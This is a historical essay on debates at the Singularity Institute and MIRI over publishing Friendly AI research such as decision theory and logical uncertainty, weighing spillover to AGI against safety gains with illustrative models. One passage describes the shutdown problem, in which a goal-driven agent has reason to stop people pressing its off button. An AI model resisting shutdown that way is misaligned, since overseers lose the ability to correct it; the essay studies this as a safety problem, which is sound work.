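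When commenters asked what he had done about it besides talk, Dai said he had turned down offers to co-author papers on UDT and had argued against others writing them. He said he would like to see his name and ideas in print as much as anybody. One commenter had advised the institute to publish respected AI work so that outsiders would stop seeing it as a doomsday cult. Dai thought the added credibility was not worth it, because the work itself would advance AI.

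Another commenter asked what counted as AI progress, and whether it included statistics, speech recognition or self-driving cars. Dai admitted that he saw no natural stopping point and that the argument extended even to computer hardware. This is a serious difficulty for his rule, and UDT is a good example of it. The theory plainly did contribute something to the problem Dai cared about, so he could not use the rule against progress that contributes nothing to decide whether to publish it. He had to judge whether the contribution outweighed the harm.

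### The slippery slope

Dai made his most developed argument against open research in a 2012 discussion of the institute's strategy. Muehlhauser had suggested that a Friendly AI project might resemble the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which pays eminent scholars well and gives them no teaching duties. Dai asked how such a place could keep anything secret. Muehlhauser answered that its researchers could confine themselves to relatively safe problems, such as coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and then act on that.

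Dai saw two problems with doing even the safe research in public. The first was that people find it hard to tell in advance whether a research problem is safe, and hard to stop once research has gathered momentum. He used himself as an example. He had become concerned that decision theory might be dangerous, but he wrote, "I'm having trouble getting even myself to stop."

The second was that the safe problems lead to the unsafe ones. To work out what people would want, a researcher has to understand what a preference is. That question leads to decision theory, which seems to require an understanding of logical uncertainty. People who start with an apparently safe problem will naturally become interested in the next one. Dai thought it would be very hard to keep them from moving on to it, or to make all of them careful enough never to leak a dangerous result or publish it to advance an academic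 career. Even if the institute chose its first researchers for their conscience and discretion, it could not choose who read their papers and took up the subject, so the problem would grow with every publication.

This argument's weakest assumption is that each step is easy enough to take. If logical uncertainty is very hard, many newcomers may study it for years and find nothing useful for building an AGI. The argument is stronger as an account of how researchers behave, since Dai himself had gone from puzzles about prediction to a theory centred on logical uncertainty, and now wished he could leave that problem alone.

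Muehlhauser replied that he, Yudkowsky and many others agreed with both points. Yudkowsky seemed set on a small secret team in a basement, while Muehlhauser was still looking for alternatives. Their agreement puzzled Dai, because the institute was already supporting research associates who could publish openly and encouraging outside work in other ways, such as a list of open problems. He asked why nobody had mentioned the slippery slope when they were discussing whether to publish papers on UDT, if the institute's leaders had known about it all along. Dai himself had only spelled it out the day before. Muehlhauser said that open work had benefits as well as drawbacks, referred him to a comment by Nesov, and promised to return to the question in his series of posts on strategy.

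Another commenter pointed out that if the institute published a list of problems too dangerous to discuss, it would draw attention to them. Without a list, though, well-meaning outsiders had no way to know what to avoid.

### Ten times the chance of success

Someone familiar with the institute's thinking explained its case for decision theory to Dai in an exchange about research priorities. An AI with a faulty decision theory might still work, but an AI that people could trust with great power would need a correct one. Yudkowsky therefore thought that, among the problems relevant to Friendly AI, decision theory had one of the best ratios of help for Friendly AI to help for harmful AI. It was also a good way for potential researchers to practise and for the institute to show technical skill.

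Dai answered that research can have an excellent ratio and still be a bad idea. Suppose that working on decision theory multiplies the chance of Friendly AI by 10 and the chance of unfriendly AI by only 1.1. Let *p* be the chance of Friendly AI without the research and *q* the chance of unfriendly AI. The research adds 9*p* to the first and 0.1*q* to the second. If a percentage point of each counts equally, one as a gain and the other as a loss, the research pays only when

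9*p* > 0.1*q*, which means *p* > *q*/90

So it is worthwhile only if the initial chance of Friendly AI was more than one ninetieth of the chance of unfriendly AI. With *q* at 50 percent, the threshold is about 0.56 percent. The table below shows one case on each side of this threshold.

| | Friendly AI | Unfriendly AI | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, without the research | 1% | 50% | 49% |
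| Case 1, with it | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Case 2, without the research | 0.1% | 50% | 49.9% |
| Case 2, with it | 1% | 55% | 44% |

In the first case, the research adds nine points to the good outcome and five to the bad one. In the second, it adds 0.9 points to the good outcome and five to the bad one, so it does harm, although the ratio that impressed Yudkowsky is the same in both cases.

Dai thought the second case might be closer to the truth. A Friendly AI team would have to solve old philosophical problems about ethics and consciousness within a few decades. It would then have to build the answers into a working design, check it, and avoid bugs that would spoil it, all before anyone else finished an AGI.

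His correspondent agreed that the case for decision theory would fail if a Friendly AI programme had almost no chance, but thought that 10 percent was too high an estimate of the increase in the chance of unfriendly AI. Decision theory would have to be quite central to AGI to have that effect, and most people who had considered it thought it was a very small piece. Dai agreed, but he had not heard a strong argument for this view and could not rule out that the right decision theory plus a few other key ideas would be enough. Another participant observed that the basic principle of maximising expected utility is already well known, and that the hard part is doing it efficiently. UDT made nothing more efficient, and Dai had described it as a brute-force search only for simplicity, so this was a good reason to expect little spillover from it.

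Dai invented the multipliers to make a logical point, and nobody had any way to measure the real ones. The example also leaves out time. Research that raises the chance of unfriendly AI may do so by bringing it forward, which costs the world some years in which it could have prepared. The most important omission is the last column of the table. Counting a point of Friendly AI and a point of unfriendly AI equally amounts to assuming that "neither" is worth exactly half as much as Friendly AI, if unfriendly AI is worth nothing. But "neither" includes futures in which people reach a good outcome by another route. If it is worth a fraction *v* of Friendly AI, the research pays only when

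*p*/*q* > *v* / (90 × (1 − *v*))

With *v* at one half, the threshold is again 1 in 90. With *v* at nine tenths, it rises to 1 in 10, and the research in the first case becomes harmful as well. With *v* at one tenth, it falls to 1 in 810, and the research in the second case becomes worthwhile. So whether to do this research depends heavily on how good the alternatives to Friendly AI are, which is what Dai and Nesov disagreed about.

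### Nesov's plan to work openly first

Nesov accepted that Friendly AI research might raise the risk of unfriendly AI within any given number of years, but he thought it would lower the risk that mattered, that nobody would ever solve the problem. From memory, he put that risk at about 95 percent if people did the research before brain emulation arrived and 97 percent if they did not. By these estimates, the research would raise the chance of eventual success from 3 percent to 5. A small difference between two guesses is weak support for any policy, but Nesov argued that even a tiny chance is worth improving.

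This led him to a plan that fitted his earlier worry about the end-game. An open project would develop the theory faster, but openness would clearly be a bad idea near the end, so he reasoned that there must be a best moment to stop encouraging it. He believed that moment had not come, since the current state of the theory was "nil". Working openly would also help prepare for a closed project. Researchers would be able to tell when they understood the problem well enough to know what a closed project should do. They would also produce enough background theory to win over "young Conways", brilliant mathematicians like John Conway who would not join a secret project with nothing to show them.

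Dai objected that the plan assumed there would be an endgame. People might decide never to attempt a Friendly AI with ordinary human researchers, and then the open research would have done harm for nothing. Even if they did attempt it, the slippery slope meant they would have to stop encouraging open work well before the closed project began. The right time to stop would depend on how large the open community had grown, how strongly it was drawn to dangerous problems, and how much influence the institute had over it.

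Nesov replied that they should postpone the decision for as long as the disadvantages of waiting were not too great, because everyone would know more later. This is reasonable if they can still act on the decision then. Dai's point about momentum was that they might not be able to. Once many people with no obligation to the institute are working on a problem, it cannot make them stop.

Another commenter, Will Newsome, wanted all such research to stop until its supporters had reached agreement with Dai or others who had reservations. He admitted that a strong emotional reaction was behind this advice.

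### The brain emulation route

Of the alternatives, Dai most wanted to protect whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. People could copy emulated researchers and run them faster than ordinary humans, and these researchers might solve the problem of Friendly AI with far more resources. The idea had support around the institute. According to a commenter in the 2010 dispute over AI articles, every participant at a workshop after the 2009 Singularity Summit hoped that brain emulation would arrive before AGI. Dai also had hopes for intelligence amplification, or making humans more intelligent.

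Dai told Nesov that open research on Friendly AI made both routes less likely to succeed, because it made unfriendly AI more likely to come first. He asked why Nesov was comparing the chances of building Friendly AI directly when he agreed that those chances were tiny. Nesov answered that the chance of winning the "second round" was tiny too, because the risk of unfriendly AI would keep rising in the meantime and the people who cared about safety would have to win a race to emulation before they could benefit from it. In terms of the formula, Dai thought *v* was high enough to be worth protecting, while Nesov thought it was low.

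Research on emulation could also help careless projects. Dai had considered speeding up neuroimaging, so that good brain scans would be ready by the time scientists could model brain cells and afford the computing power. If the scans came last, only projects willing to accept crude copies could go ahead, and a crude copy might be insane or not recognisably human. His correspondent on research priorities objected that better scanning would help every emulation project without favouring the careful ones, whereas work on decision theory would at least bring talented people into AI safety. A commenter in *Will the emulations save us from the robots* doubted that even a good copy would be safe, because nobody could design a powerful emulated human to be provably friendly from the start, and its makers would have to teach or constrain it.

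More recently, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* has applied the argument against open Friendly AI research to emulation itself. It argues that work toward a whole emulation would inevitably produce partial ones first, and that these would give AI researchers dangerous capabilities before the safe version existed. If so, Dai's alternative would help people building AGI in much the same way as published decision theory, and perhaps more, since a partial copy of a brain is a working mechanism and UDT is not. This weakens Dai's case against Nesov but does not show that open research on Friendly AI was safe.

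Dai himself stayed involved in decision theory research. After the institute became MIRI, a reader saw him listed on its website as attending a future workshop and asked whether he was worried about adding to the risk. Dai replied that he was human and had conflicting motivations, and that he was going because he was "really curious what direction the participants will take decision theory".

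## The institute's research agenda and the part it kept secret, 2011–2014

The list of open problems that puzzled Wei Dai was Luke Muehlhauser's idea. He first suggested it soon after the Singularity Institute hired him as an intern in April 2011, and described it fully in *How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction* (2012), a series of posts about projects the institute was considering. People who became convinced that Friendly AI was important often first asked what the technical research agenda was, but the institute had explained little of it. Muehlhauser proposed a document called "Open Problems in Friendly AI", which would state the problems as formally as possible.

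### The problems Muehlhauser thought safe

He did not mean to include everything. Much of the agenda should stay secret, he wrote, for the same reasons one might hide "the DNA for a synthesized supervirus". But some of it was safe to explain, so that a broad research community could contribute. He named five such problems and said there were several others:

- a version of Solomonoff induction in second-order logic
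- a "non-Cartesian" version of Solomonoff induction
- a way to derive utility functions from psychologically realistic models of how people decide
- formal definitions of value extrapolation, the idea behind Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition
- economic models of self-improving systems, for example of how fast they would take off

The first two would fill gaps in Solomonoff's ideal predictor. The predictor considers only programs, so it assigns zero probability to any world that no program could simulate, such as one with a machine that solves problems no ordinary computer can. Evidence cannot raise a probability of zero, so the predictor would keep ruling out the machine however often it observed the machine working. Second-order logic can describe such worlds, and a predictor whose hypotheses were statements in that logic could assign them a probability above zero.

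The word "non-Cartesian" refers to Descartes, who separated the mind from the physical world. Solomonoff's predictor, like AIXI, is outside the world it learns about, so it has no hypothesis in which something damages or copies it. A real AI runs on a computer inside the world, so it needs hypotheses that include that computer. Nobody knew how to list those hypotheses or say which were simplest.

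Solutions to these two problems would be ideals, much like AIXI, that no computer could run, and the other three problems are about human values and economics. A careless AGI builder would have little use for solutions to any of them, so Muehlhauser's description of the list as safe broadly fits. But one commenter thought updateless decision theory already solved the non-Cartesian problem well enough. If so, an adequate solution to a problem on the safe list was the theory that Dai did not want in academic journals.

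The comparison with a supervirus is less convincing. A DNA sequence is a complete recipe a laboratory can follow, whereas a research agenda is a set of questions. It could still save a rival some time by showing which questions are worth asking. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes the historian Michael Gordin on a similar dispute among American officials about the atomic bomb in the late 1940s. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, cared most about guarding the advanced technical details. His opponents thought knowing the general outline would save a rival more time. Muehlhauser, who wanted to hide part of an outline, was closer to Groves's opponents, though the institute had few technical details to guard.

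Under Muehlhauser's plan, Yudkowsky would spend a month describing the problems in LessWrong posts. Muehlhauser would then organise about ten researchers to rewrite the posts in academic form over several months. He estimated that this would require two months of Yudkowsky's time, 150 hours of his own and $40,000 for the other contributors. He did not much mind where the document appeared, because he expected to email it to people who were already interested.

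By early 2013 Yudkowsky was writing a series of posts describing research problems. The second was the draft on tiling agents, which dealt with self-modification, a subject on which he had once refused to publish a theory. That October he still had many problems to describe and was thinking of posting first drafts on Facebook.

### Deciding case by case

The institute had no general rule about which results to publish. Early in 2013, someone there told a questioner that it had to decide case by case, and mentioned a meeting the following week with Yudkowsky and a few others about one piece of research. The institute could publish questions that posed little information hazard (risk from spreading true information), such as those in the open problems series.

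This account does not identify the result, the other people at the meeting or the standard they meant to apply, and it is unclear what they decided. The institute did release some of its work from that period. At a workshop in November 2012, researchers developed a way to treat mathematical truth with probabilities. Within a year, one of them, Paul Christiano, had given a talk on it at Harvard and was writing a journal article.

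Reviewing each result separately makes sense if the fear is that a particular result is dangerous, but someone who knew the research gave a different reason for secrecy on LessWrong. A reader there had gathered that a lot of the research was too dangerous to describe. This person replied that it was not a lot, and that as far as they knew, no present knowledge was imminently dangerous. They said the purpose was to build up a long-term advantage for Friendly AI projects over other AGI projects, which would be impossible if researchers shared every line of work until it became dangerous.

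On this view, a committee that asked only whether a result was dangerous would release everything, and the institute would never build up an advantage. To gain a lead, it would have to withhold results that were harmless by themselves. A sceptic in the same discussion doubted that anyone could do this for long. The sceptic thought a group could hide a small trade secret but not a large body of knowledge, because people and information now move around too freely.

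Much of the unpublished material was not secret. Will Newsome had explained that he and others were making no special effort to hide their lists of hundreds of subproblems, but hadn't tried to publicise "quarter-done brainstorming sessions". After the institute became MIRI, someone who attended its strategy meetings wrote that discussion quickly reached arguments Yudkowsky and a colleague had known for more than five years, and that a lot of this thinking was still not written down.

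### The objection that a careful team would lose

Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala, like Shane Legg, thought the institute would probably not be first to build an AGI, even if nothing leaked. The institute led the world in Friendliness theory because almost nobody else was working on it, but they saw no reason to expect it to be ahead of AGI projects such as OpenCog, a big, messy open-source system that combined many imperfect methods.

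People at the institute had told Fox and Sotala that its design would have a decisive advantage. This claim extended Yudkowsky's argument that safety cannot come last. On this view, the institute would settle basic questions of AGI architecture while designing for Friendliness, and another builder could save a lot of effort by using the answers. Fox and Sotala thought this assumed that every rival design rested on hopelessly misguided principles.

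They also doubted that a theory would take the institute so far. Researchers had scaled AIXI down only to toy systems, and an AGI based on the institute's theory would have to depart from it as much as those systems departed from AIXI. The proof of Friendliness would then not cover the system that ran, so that system would need the same imperfect safeguards as everyone else's.

The belief in a decisive advantage is an awkward argument for secrecy. If the design would save other builders years, withholding it protects the institute's lead but also keeps the safety theory from any other project that finishes first. In the model of the safety margin, a secret theory has an *s* of zero for every project except the institute's own. Secrecy therefore helps only if the institute has a fair chance of finishing first, or can hand the theory privately to a careful project that is about to finish.

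The person who described the case-by-case rule did not expect the institute's design to be ahead of others. They hoped instead to build relationships with the leading AGI researchers 10 to 40 years later and give them Friendliness research, while watching for information hazards. But if safety depends on architecture, the institute's most useful advice to those researchers would be about architecture, which by the institute's own reasoning was also the advice most likely to speed up their work.

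If Fox and Sotala were right that the theory would be of little use to a team building a messy system, secrecy protected very little, but it would still have deprived the institute of outside criticism.

Their own proposal was to work on imperfect safety measures for imperfect AGIs as well as on the theory, and to offer theoretical insights to the people building such systems. They gave a rough calculation. Suppose the pure theory has a 10 percent chance of providing complete safety, while a more modest approach has a 40 percent chance of providing measures that work 40 percent of the time. The overall chances of safety are

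pure theory: 0.10 × 1.00 = 10 percent

modest approach: 0.40 × 0.40 = 16 percent

As Fox and Sotala understood him, Yudkowsky considered safety for messy systems impossible, which would make the second figure close to zero. They answered that when people intuitively estimate 99 percent, they are usually justified in claiming only about 70 percent. If a messy AGI has a 99 percent chance of disaster, a 10 percent chance of a perfect theory is much better. If the true figure is 70 percent, the messy AGI is three times as likely to turn out well as the theory is to succeed. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the case for a single secret project depended on near certainty that every other approach would fail.

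Fox and Sotala allowed that the people building messy AGIs might be better placed than the institute to make them safe, in which case the institute should concentrate on theory, where it had no competition. This division of labour would be a reason to publish, because the theory could help those builders only if they could read it.

### Whether a small nonprofit could keep a secret

Dai asked Muehlhauser what would stop someone from stealing or leaking MIRI's unpublished results. Dai thought a team would have to get most of the way to an AGI before it could start on many of the problems specific to Friendliness. It would then spend a long time solving them while holding a nearly complete AGI design that it could not yet safely use. Muehlhauser agreed that this was "a big worry". He presumed that the team would rely on security like that of the Manhattan Project and secret projects at the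 National Security Agency, which had mostly worked.

Dai replied that defending information costs much more than stealing it. The defender has to protect every computer and employee, while an attacker needs only one weak point. Governments paid for this protection at the projects Muehlhauser named, but MIRI was a small charity. If its research ever became valuable enough to steal, the likely thieves would include governments and large companies.

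LessWrong members had already argued about the Manhattan Project when discussing how the institute should do research. One called it a very misleading example, because it employed a sizeable share of the Western world's physicists, and its scientific leaders encouraged them to share information so they could find each other's mistakes without outside review. A handful of people working in secret, the member argued, would very probably be wrong, and with AGI that could kill everyone. The project also kept its secrets badly. Another member pointed out that most of the Soviet spies of the time were convinced communists rather than paid traitors. People on a secret AI project might also have qualms, and better locks would not stop them from talking.

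Unlike the Manhattan Project, the institute did not yet face a large, organised enemy, so it could hope to attract less attention. Dai thought avoiding attention altogether was probably the best protection against theft, but incompatible with asking the public for donations. Muehlhauser suggested that a single person could discreetly fund some versions of a Friendly AI team. Dai saw three difficulties with this. A hidden team would struggle to recruit talented people. One donor might not be able to pay for a large enough team, and a small one was more likely to build an unfriendly AI by accident because fewer people would be checking the work. And Yudkowsky was probably already known to most AGI researchers, so the hidden team would have to replace him.

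Dai made the stronger argument in this exchange. Muehlhauser's examples show that a rich state can delay the spread of a secret, but he did not explain in either of his proposals how a publicly funded charity could do the same.

### Public goods or an AI of its own

Secrecy also made the institute hard for donors to judge. Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) that people had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate the institute, and that GiveWell did not plan to recommend it. On 27 October 2013 he, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser to discuss MIRI's strategy. Karnofsky began by saying that he, Steinhardt and Amodei often complained to each other about MIRI's bad strategy, but added, "I don't really know what you guys are doing or why".

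Yudkowsky answered that civilisation was not dealing with AI friendliness, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". Karnofsky then asked whether MIRI should be thinking mainly about building its own Friendly AI, perhaps with another organisation, "rather than putting out public goods", meaning research that anyone could use. The two aims call for opposite policies on publication. Nobody answered him directly, and the conversation moved on to whether safety has to be part of an AI from the start.

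Muehlhauser returned to the issue much later, according to Open Philanthropy's transcript. He thought the substantive disagreement was whether people could tackle most of the AI problem in public or needed better information security, since "you can use FAI knowledge to build AGI and somebody will do that". Karnofsky thought the problem was far too hard for a team that Yudkowsky had picked and trained. He thought it needed a large, decentralised community of brilliant academics and should become a field like string theory.

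Yudkowsky said he would find this much more attractive if he could picture a way for everyone to know how to build a Friendly AI without anyone having known how to build an AGI five years earlier. This follows from his view that most of Friendly AI is AGI. If an open field learns the whole subject, it learns the AGI part along the way, so careless builders know enough to build an AGI some years before careful builders know enough to build a Friendly one.

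Karnofsky answered that people could agree to wait during those years. He said that people had in the past recognised a technology as dangerous and agreed not to do certain things with it until everyone was ready, often with the government taking control, and he proposed studying such cases. Amodei added that DARPA, the US military's research agency, had for a time declined to fund synthetic biology because of safety concerns. Yudkowsky doubted that politicians could understand AI well enough to act. He thought that a letter like the one Einstein sent Roosevelt about nuclear chain reactions would not get a president's attention today. So they disagreed more about whether institutions could contain spillover than about spillover itself.

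Yudkowsky's worry about acceleration extended beyond MIRI's own papers. Amodei recalled hearing him say several times that efforts to make science more honest might be bad, because they would speed up AI research more than Friendly AI research. Yudkowsky replied that this was harder to argue for scientific debate in particular, but he now had mixed feelings about any news, good or bad, of academic growth.

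MIRI's (2014) summary of the meeting lists twelve disagreements. Whether to work in public is not among them, though the participants removed a couple of points because they could not agree on the wording. One of the twelve suggests a simpler reason why MIRI had shared so little. Yudkowsky believed he had to make a problem precise, to the point of being 50 or 80 percent solved, before he could pass it to academics. Steinhardt and Amodei thought a plain English description would be enough.

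Yudkowsky applied this standard to the obstacle from Löb's theorem that MIRI had recently publicised. He told the visitors that it might not be an obstacle to real AI at all, but he valued it because it was precise and mathematical. He found it extremely difficult to separate out anything else that other people could work on. At one point he wondered whether to show people an outline full of further problems. He attributed the delay in sharing it to the need to make the problems precise, and did not suggest that the outline was too dangerous to share.

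Muehlhauser had reasons for openness that had little to do with the content of the research. He had moved MIRI from strategy to technical work at the start of 2013, partly because technical work attracted cleverer people and got more attention from academics, which it could not do if MIRI kept it secret.

### The agenda of 2014

The following year, MIRI published a full technical agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), which described six research topics. Muehlhauser had not named three of these as safe in 2012, and people around the institute had treated those three as sensitive. The table below compares the agenda's topics with Muehlhauser's 2012 list.

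| Subject | Muehlhauser's safe list, 2012 | Soares and Fallenstein's agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction by an agent inside its world | Named | Part of "realistic world-models" |
| Solomonoff induction in second-order logic | Named | Not a separate topic |
| Human values | Two problems named | "Value specification" |
| Economics of self-improvement | Named | Not a separate topic |
| Decision theory | Not named | A separate topic |
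| Logical uncertainty | Not named | A separate topic |
| Reasoning about smarter successors | Not named | "Vingean reflection" |
| AIs that accept correction | Not named | "Error-tolerant agent designs" |

Dai had argued against papers on decision theory and was more worried about logical uncertainty. Vingean reflection, named after the writer Vernor Vinge, is the problem of how an agent can trust a successor whose actions it cannot predict, and it covers much of what Yudkowsky had called a potential weapon. The topics MIRI released in 2014 were not what it had been hiding in 2012, because an earlier overview on LessWrong had already presented decision theory, logical uncertainty and reflection as open problems. Muehlhauser had also said that his list was incomplete. Whatever he had in mind when he wrote about a supervirus must have been more specific, such as a promising approach or an account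 of how the topics fit together.

Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that were tractable, neglected by other researchers, impossible to delegate safely to an AI, and "focused", meaning useful for designing aligned systems in particular and not just intelligent systems in general. They called a system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. The last criterion applies the principle of differential progress to the choice of research. It reduces the need for secrecy, because a result that helps only with alignment is safe to publish.

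Their argument for decision theory shows how a topic could meet it. They thought existing methods of reasoning about what would happen if an agent acted differently were flawed but probably good enough to support a smarter-than-human system. A careless builder could therefore use those methods, and only someone who wanted the system to decide well without supervision would need the improved theory.

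Soares and Fallenstein also compared their task to Claude Shannon's work on chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe had argued that no machine could play the game, because no move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal solution that searches a tree of possible moves and replies. No computer could search the whole tree, but his description gave people the concepts to understand practical programs. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to provide similar foundations for general intelligence. The comparison undermines their own criterion, since search trees helped everyone who wanted to build a strong chess program, and foundations for general intelligence might likewise help everyone who wanted to build an AGI.

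The research on error tolerance meets the criterion best. At the October 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky asked the visitors to design an agent that can rewrite itself but has no reason to remove its own shutdown button. An agent that wants to build the tallest possible stack of red blocks, for example, will build a shorter one if somebody turns it off, so it has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the button. The agenda turned this into the shutdown problem, which is to find preferences that make an agent shut down when someone presses the button but give it no incentive to cause or prevent the press. A solution would make an AI easier to control without making it any better at its task.

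Logical uncertainty is much harder to defend as a focused topic. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that a smarter-than-human agent would have to do almost all its reasoning under logical uncertainty, whatever its goals.

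## Logical uncertainty: research expected to bring AGI sooner

In 2015 Nate Soares, who had just become MIRI's executive director, wrote that a good theory of logical uncertainty would quite probably bring AGI sooner, but that MIRI should work on one anyway. MIRI published a partial theory the following year, after checking whether it was dangerous.

### Uncertainty that thinking can remove

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) separates empirical from logical uncertainty using the example of someone who knows exactly what program a computer is running but is unsure of its output. If the program's input depends on a coin toss they did not see, their uncertainty is empirical, and they have to look at the coin to resolve it. If the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, their uncertainty is logical, and they could resolve it by thinking,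 without observing anything new. When the mathematician Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between prime numbers, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to become more confident of the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, but they could not use probability theory to work out how much more confident to be.

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about logical facts. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Let B be the statement that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If B is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. A perfect reasoner must then be as sure of B as of 1 + 1 = 2. If B is false, the reasoner must be certain that it is false. The theory therefore never allows a probability of about 10 percent, which is the sensible answer for a person who hasn't worked out the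 digit.

Any capable AI has to cope with being unable to work out everything that follows from what it knows. The best move in a chess position follows from the rules, but a chess program has no time to work through every continuation, so it scores positions by rough estimates. Someone at MIRI told Open Philanthropy that advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic, but that any AGI would face problems in which it could deduce only a little of what it needed to know. An AI meant to be safe has an extra use for a theory of logical uncertainty. If it is going to rewrite itself, it has to judge what the new program will do without running it first. An agent that follows updateless decision theory needs the same ability to compare its possible rules.

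A chess program does all this without any theory of logical uncertainty. Andrew Critch allows for that in *Logical Induction*, his slides on MIRI's work on the subject. He expected some convergence because he thought other approaches to alignment would have to address logical uncertainty "implicitly or explicitly". If AGI builders can also handle it implicitly, a formal theory might save them little time.

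### The 2013 argument about timelines

Wei Dai had worried about logical uncertainty research since at least 2011, and he raised it again in 2013 in a LessWrong thread called *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* In that thread, Yudkowsky would not put a number on MIRI's chances and rejected the argument that a tiny chance of saving the world is worth funding. Dai did not object to multiplying a small probability by a large benefit, but he pointed out that this justifies the work only if the work does no harm. He thought it did harm by shortening timelines and perhaps, in its later stages, by directly producing an unfriendly AI.

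Dai made his specific charge during the exchange with Luke Muehlhauser about information security. Muehlhauser had said that MIRI could start on problems specific to Friendliness. Dai replied that it could, but that it had instead chosen problems that "do shorten AI timelines", such as decision theory and logical uncertainty. He listed other problems that, as far as anyone could tell, did not shorten them: consciousness, ethics, the foundations of ethics, and metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical questions are and how people can answer them.

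Yudkowsky was "really unconvinced" that MIRI's work could reasonably be expected to do more harm than good. He thought people should mostly not release information that shortens the time to AGI. But he saw no plausible way for a planet to survive without something like MIRI, and he wanted work on the mathematics to start as early as possible. Dai answered, "Every AGI researcher is unconvinced by that, about their own work."

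One commenter, Paul Crowley, found it odd to class someone working explicitly on benevolence with people who expected it to come about without deliberate effort. Dai explained that he had meant only that people whose work does harm usually don't believe it does, so outsiders learn little from the fact that Yudkowsky did not believe his own work was harmful. This is right, but it only removes a piece of evidence in MIRI's favour, and whether the work was harmful still depended on its content.

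Yudkowsky also argued that good deeds rarely backfire, and said it had taken him years to accept that AGI research could have perverse results. He asked Dai for a concrete alternative. Besides working on the safer problems, Dai favoured researching strategy, warning people about AGI, and enhancing human intelligence, preferably through a government that could use the enhancement to take an insurmountable technological lead. In response to the claim about backfires, Dai asked about physics, biotechnology and nanotechnology, any of which might lead to a disaster or a new weapon. His examples were mostly of harms that could happen but had not yet, so they are weak evidence about how often research backfires.

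In his post *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, Dai wrote that philosophers have taken many steps in the right direction but have fully solved almost no significant problem, so a Friendly AI team could hardly be confident in its own new philosophical ideas. In the comments, he argued that if Friendly AI is harder than it looked, working on it now does less good, while the harm from spillover that shortens AGI timelines is as large as before.

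In that discussion, Muehlhauser doubted that a nonprofit would meaningfully accelerate AGI, and he expected MIRI's value to come from something other than building a Friendly AI first. If a nonprofit's effect on AGI is that small, *a* in the race model is close to zero, though an organisation too small to speed up AGI may also be too small to speed up safety. Muehlhauser also asked whether Dai wouldn't prefer an AI with 120 points of safety effort to one with 40. Dai was not sure, because an AI with almost the right goals, unlike one that only makes paperclips, would still have goals involving people, and a small error in those goals might make it produce suffering. Muehlhauser had already accepted this point in an earlier conversation.

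Some people doing the work also had doubts. Carl Shulman, a research fellow at MIRI, listed reasons why MIRI's impact would be much smaller than that of AI safety as a whole. One was that MIRI might contribute to AI progress, which made it uncertain whether its effects were good or bad. He still thought that MIRI's existence had reduced the risk of human extinction, by less than ten percentage points. A researcher who worked on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, an early approach to logical uncertainty, told a critic that AI progress was probably harmful to society. The researcher found it plausible that even theoretical work by safety-minded people did net harm, unless one counted the good reputation it earned them. With reputation included, the case for the work seemed fairly clear to the researcher, who admitted that this reasoning might be self-serving.

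### Soares's answer

In June 2015, Soares took questions on a forum for effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Dai asked how Soares knew that MIRI's strategy had positive expected impact, given that the ideas MIRI published might eventually help others build unfriendly AI.

Soares saw only two routes to a good future. In one, somebody builds an aligned AGI powerful enough to stop misaligned systems from improving themselves explosively. The other requires a very large amount of global coordination, so that humanity can either take its time or go straight to whole brain emulation without anyone first building a crude brain-like AI. Both looked hard, but he thought the aligned AGI was slightly more promising. He also strongly supported attempts to make coordination easier.

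Soares thought that almost everything led to unfriendly AI without work like MIRI's. If the work helped careless builders, it would therefore mostly make bad outcomes happen sooner rather than replace good ones. It would also lead to some good outcomes, because nobody could build an aligned AGI without it. Soares called this a fair trade.

He used logical uncertainty as an example of the tradeoff. A good formal understanding of it, he wrote, was "quite likely to shorten AI timelines". But he would rather have ten years and end up with practical systems built on a decade of formal understanding than have twenty years and end up with systems made from nineteen years of hacks and one year of patches. He wrote that keeping the aligned route open meant risking improvements in AI capabilities. His rule of thumb was to try to put out a big fire when you see one, without spending too long worrying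 that you might start a worse one elsewhere.

This was more candid than Yudkowsky's answer in 2013. Soares accepted Dai's factual claim about timelines and disputed only whether it mattered. The rule about fires is less helpful, because Dai was asking whether MIRI's work would reduce the danger or add to it.

### How likely a good outcome is anyway

The race model gives one condition for the trade. In Soares's example, AGI arrives in year 20 without the research and in year 10 with it, so *a* is ten. With the research, the foundations are ready in year 10, just in time. Suppose that without it they would be ready in year *T*. Then *s* is *T* − 10, and

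change in margin = (*T* − 10) − 10 = *T* − 20

So the trade widens the margin only if nobody else would have worked out the foundations within twenty years. Soares assumed this when he supposed that developers would spend nineteen of those years using hacks.

The model treats being in time as the whole of success, and Soares's argument is really about probabilities. Let *g* be the chance of a good outcome without the research, by any route. Suppose the research rescues a fraction *w* of the futures that would have gone badly, and ruins a fraction *k* of those that would have gone well, because AGI arrives before people are ready. Then

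new chance = *g* + (1 − *g*) × *w* − *g* × *k*

The table shows what happens if *w* is 2 percent and *k* is 10 percent. Both figures are invented.

| Chance of a good outcome without the research | Wins created | Wins lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9 points | 0.5 points | +1.4 points |
| 20% | 1.6 points | 2.0 points | −0.4 points |
| 50% | 1.0 points | 5.0 points | −4.0 points |

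In every row, the research gives the same amount of help to a future that is going badly, but in the last two rows it still does net harm. With these figures, the research breaks even when *g* is one in six. Soares could ignore *k* because he thought *g* was close to zero, and nearly all of the disagreement is about that estimate.

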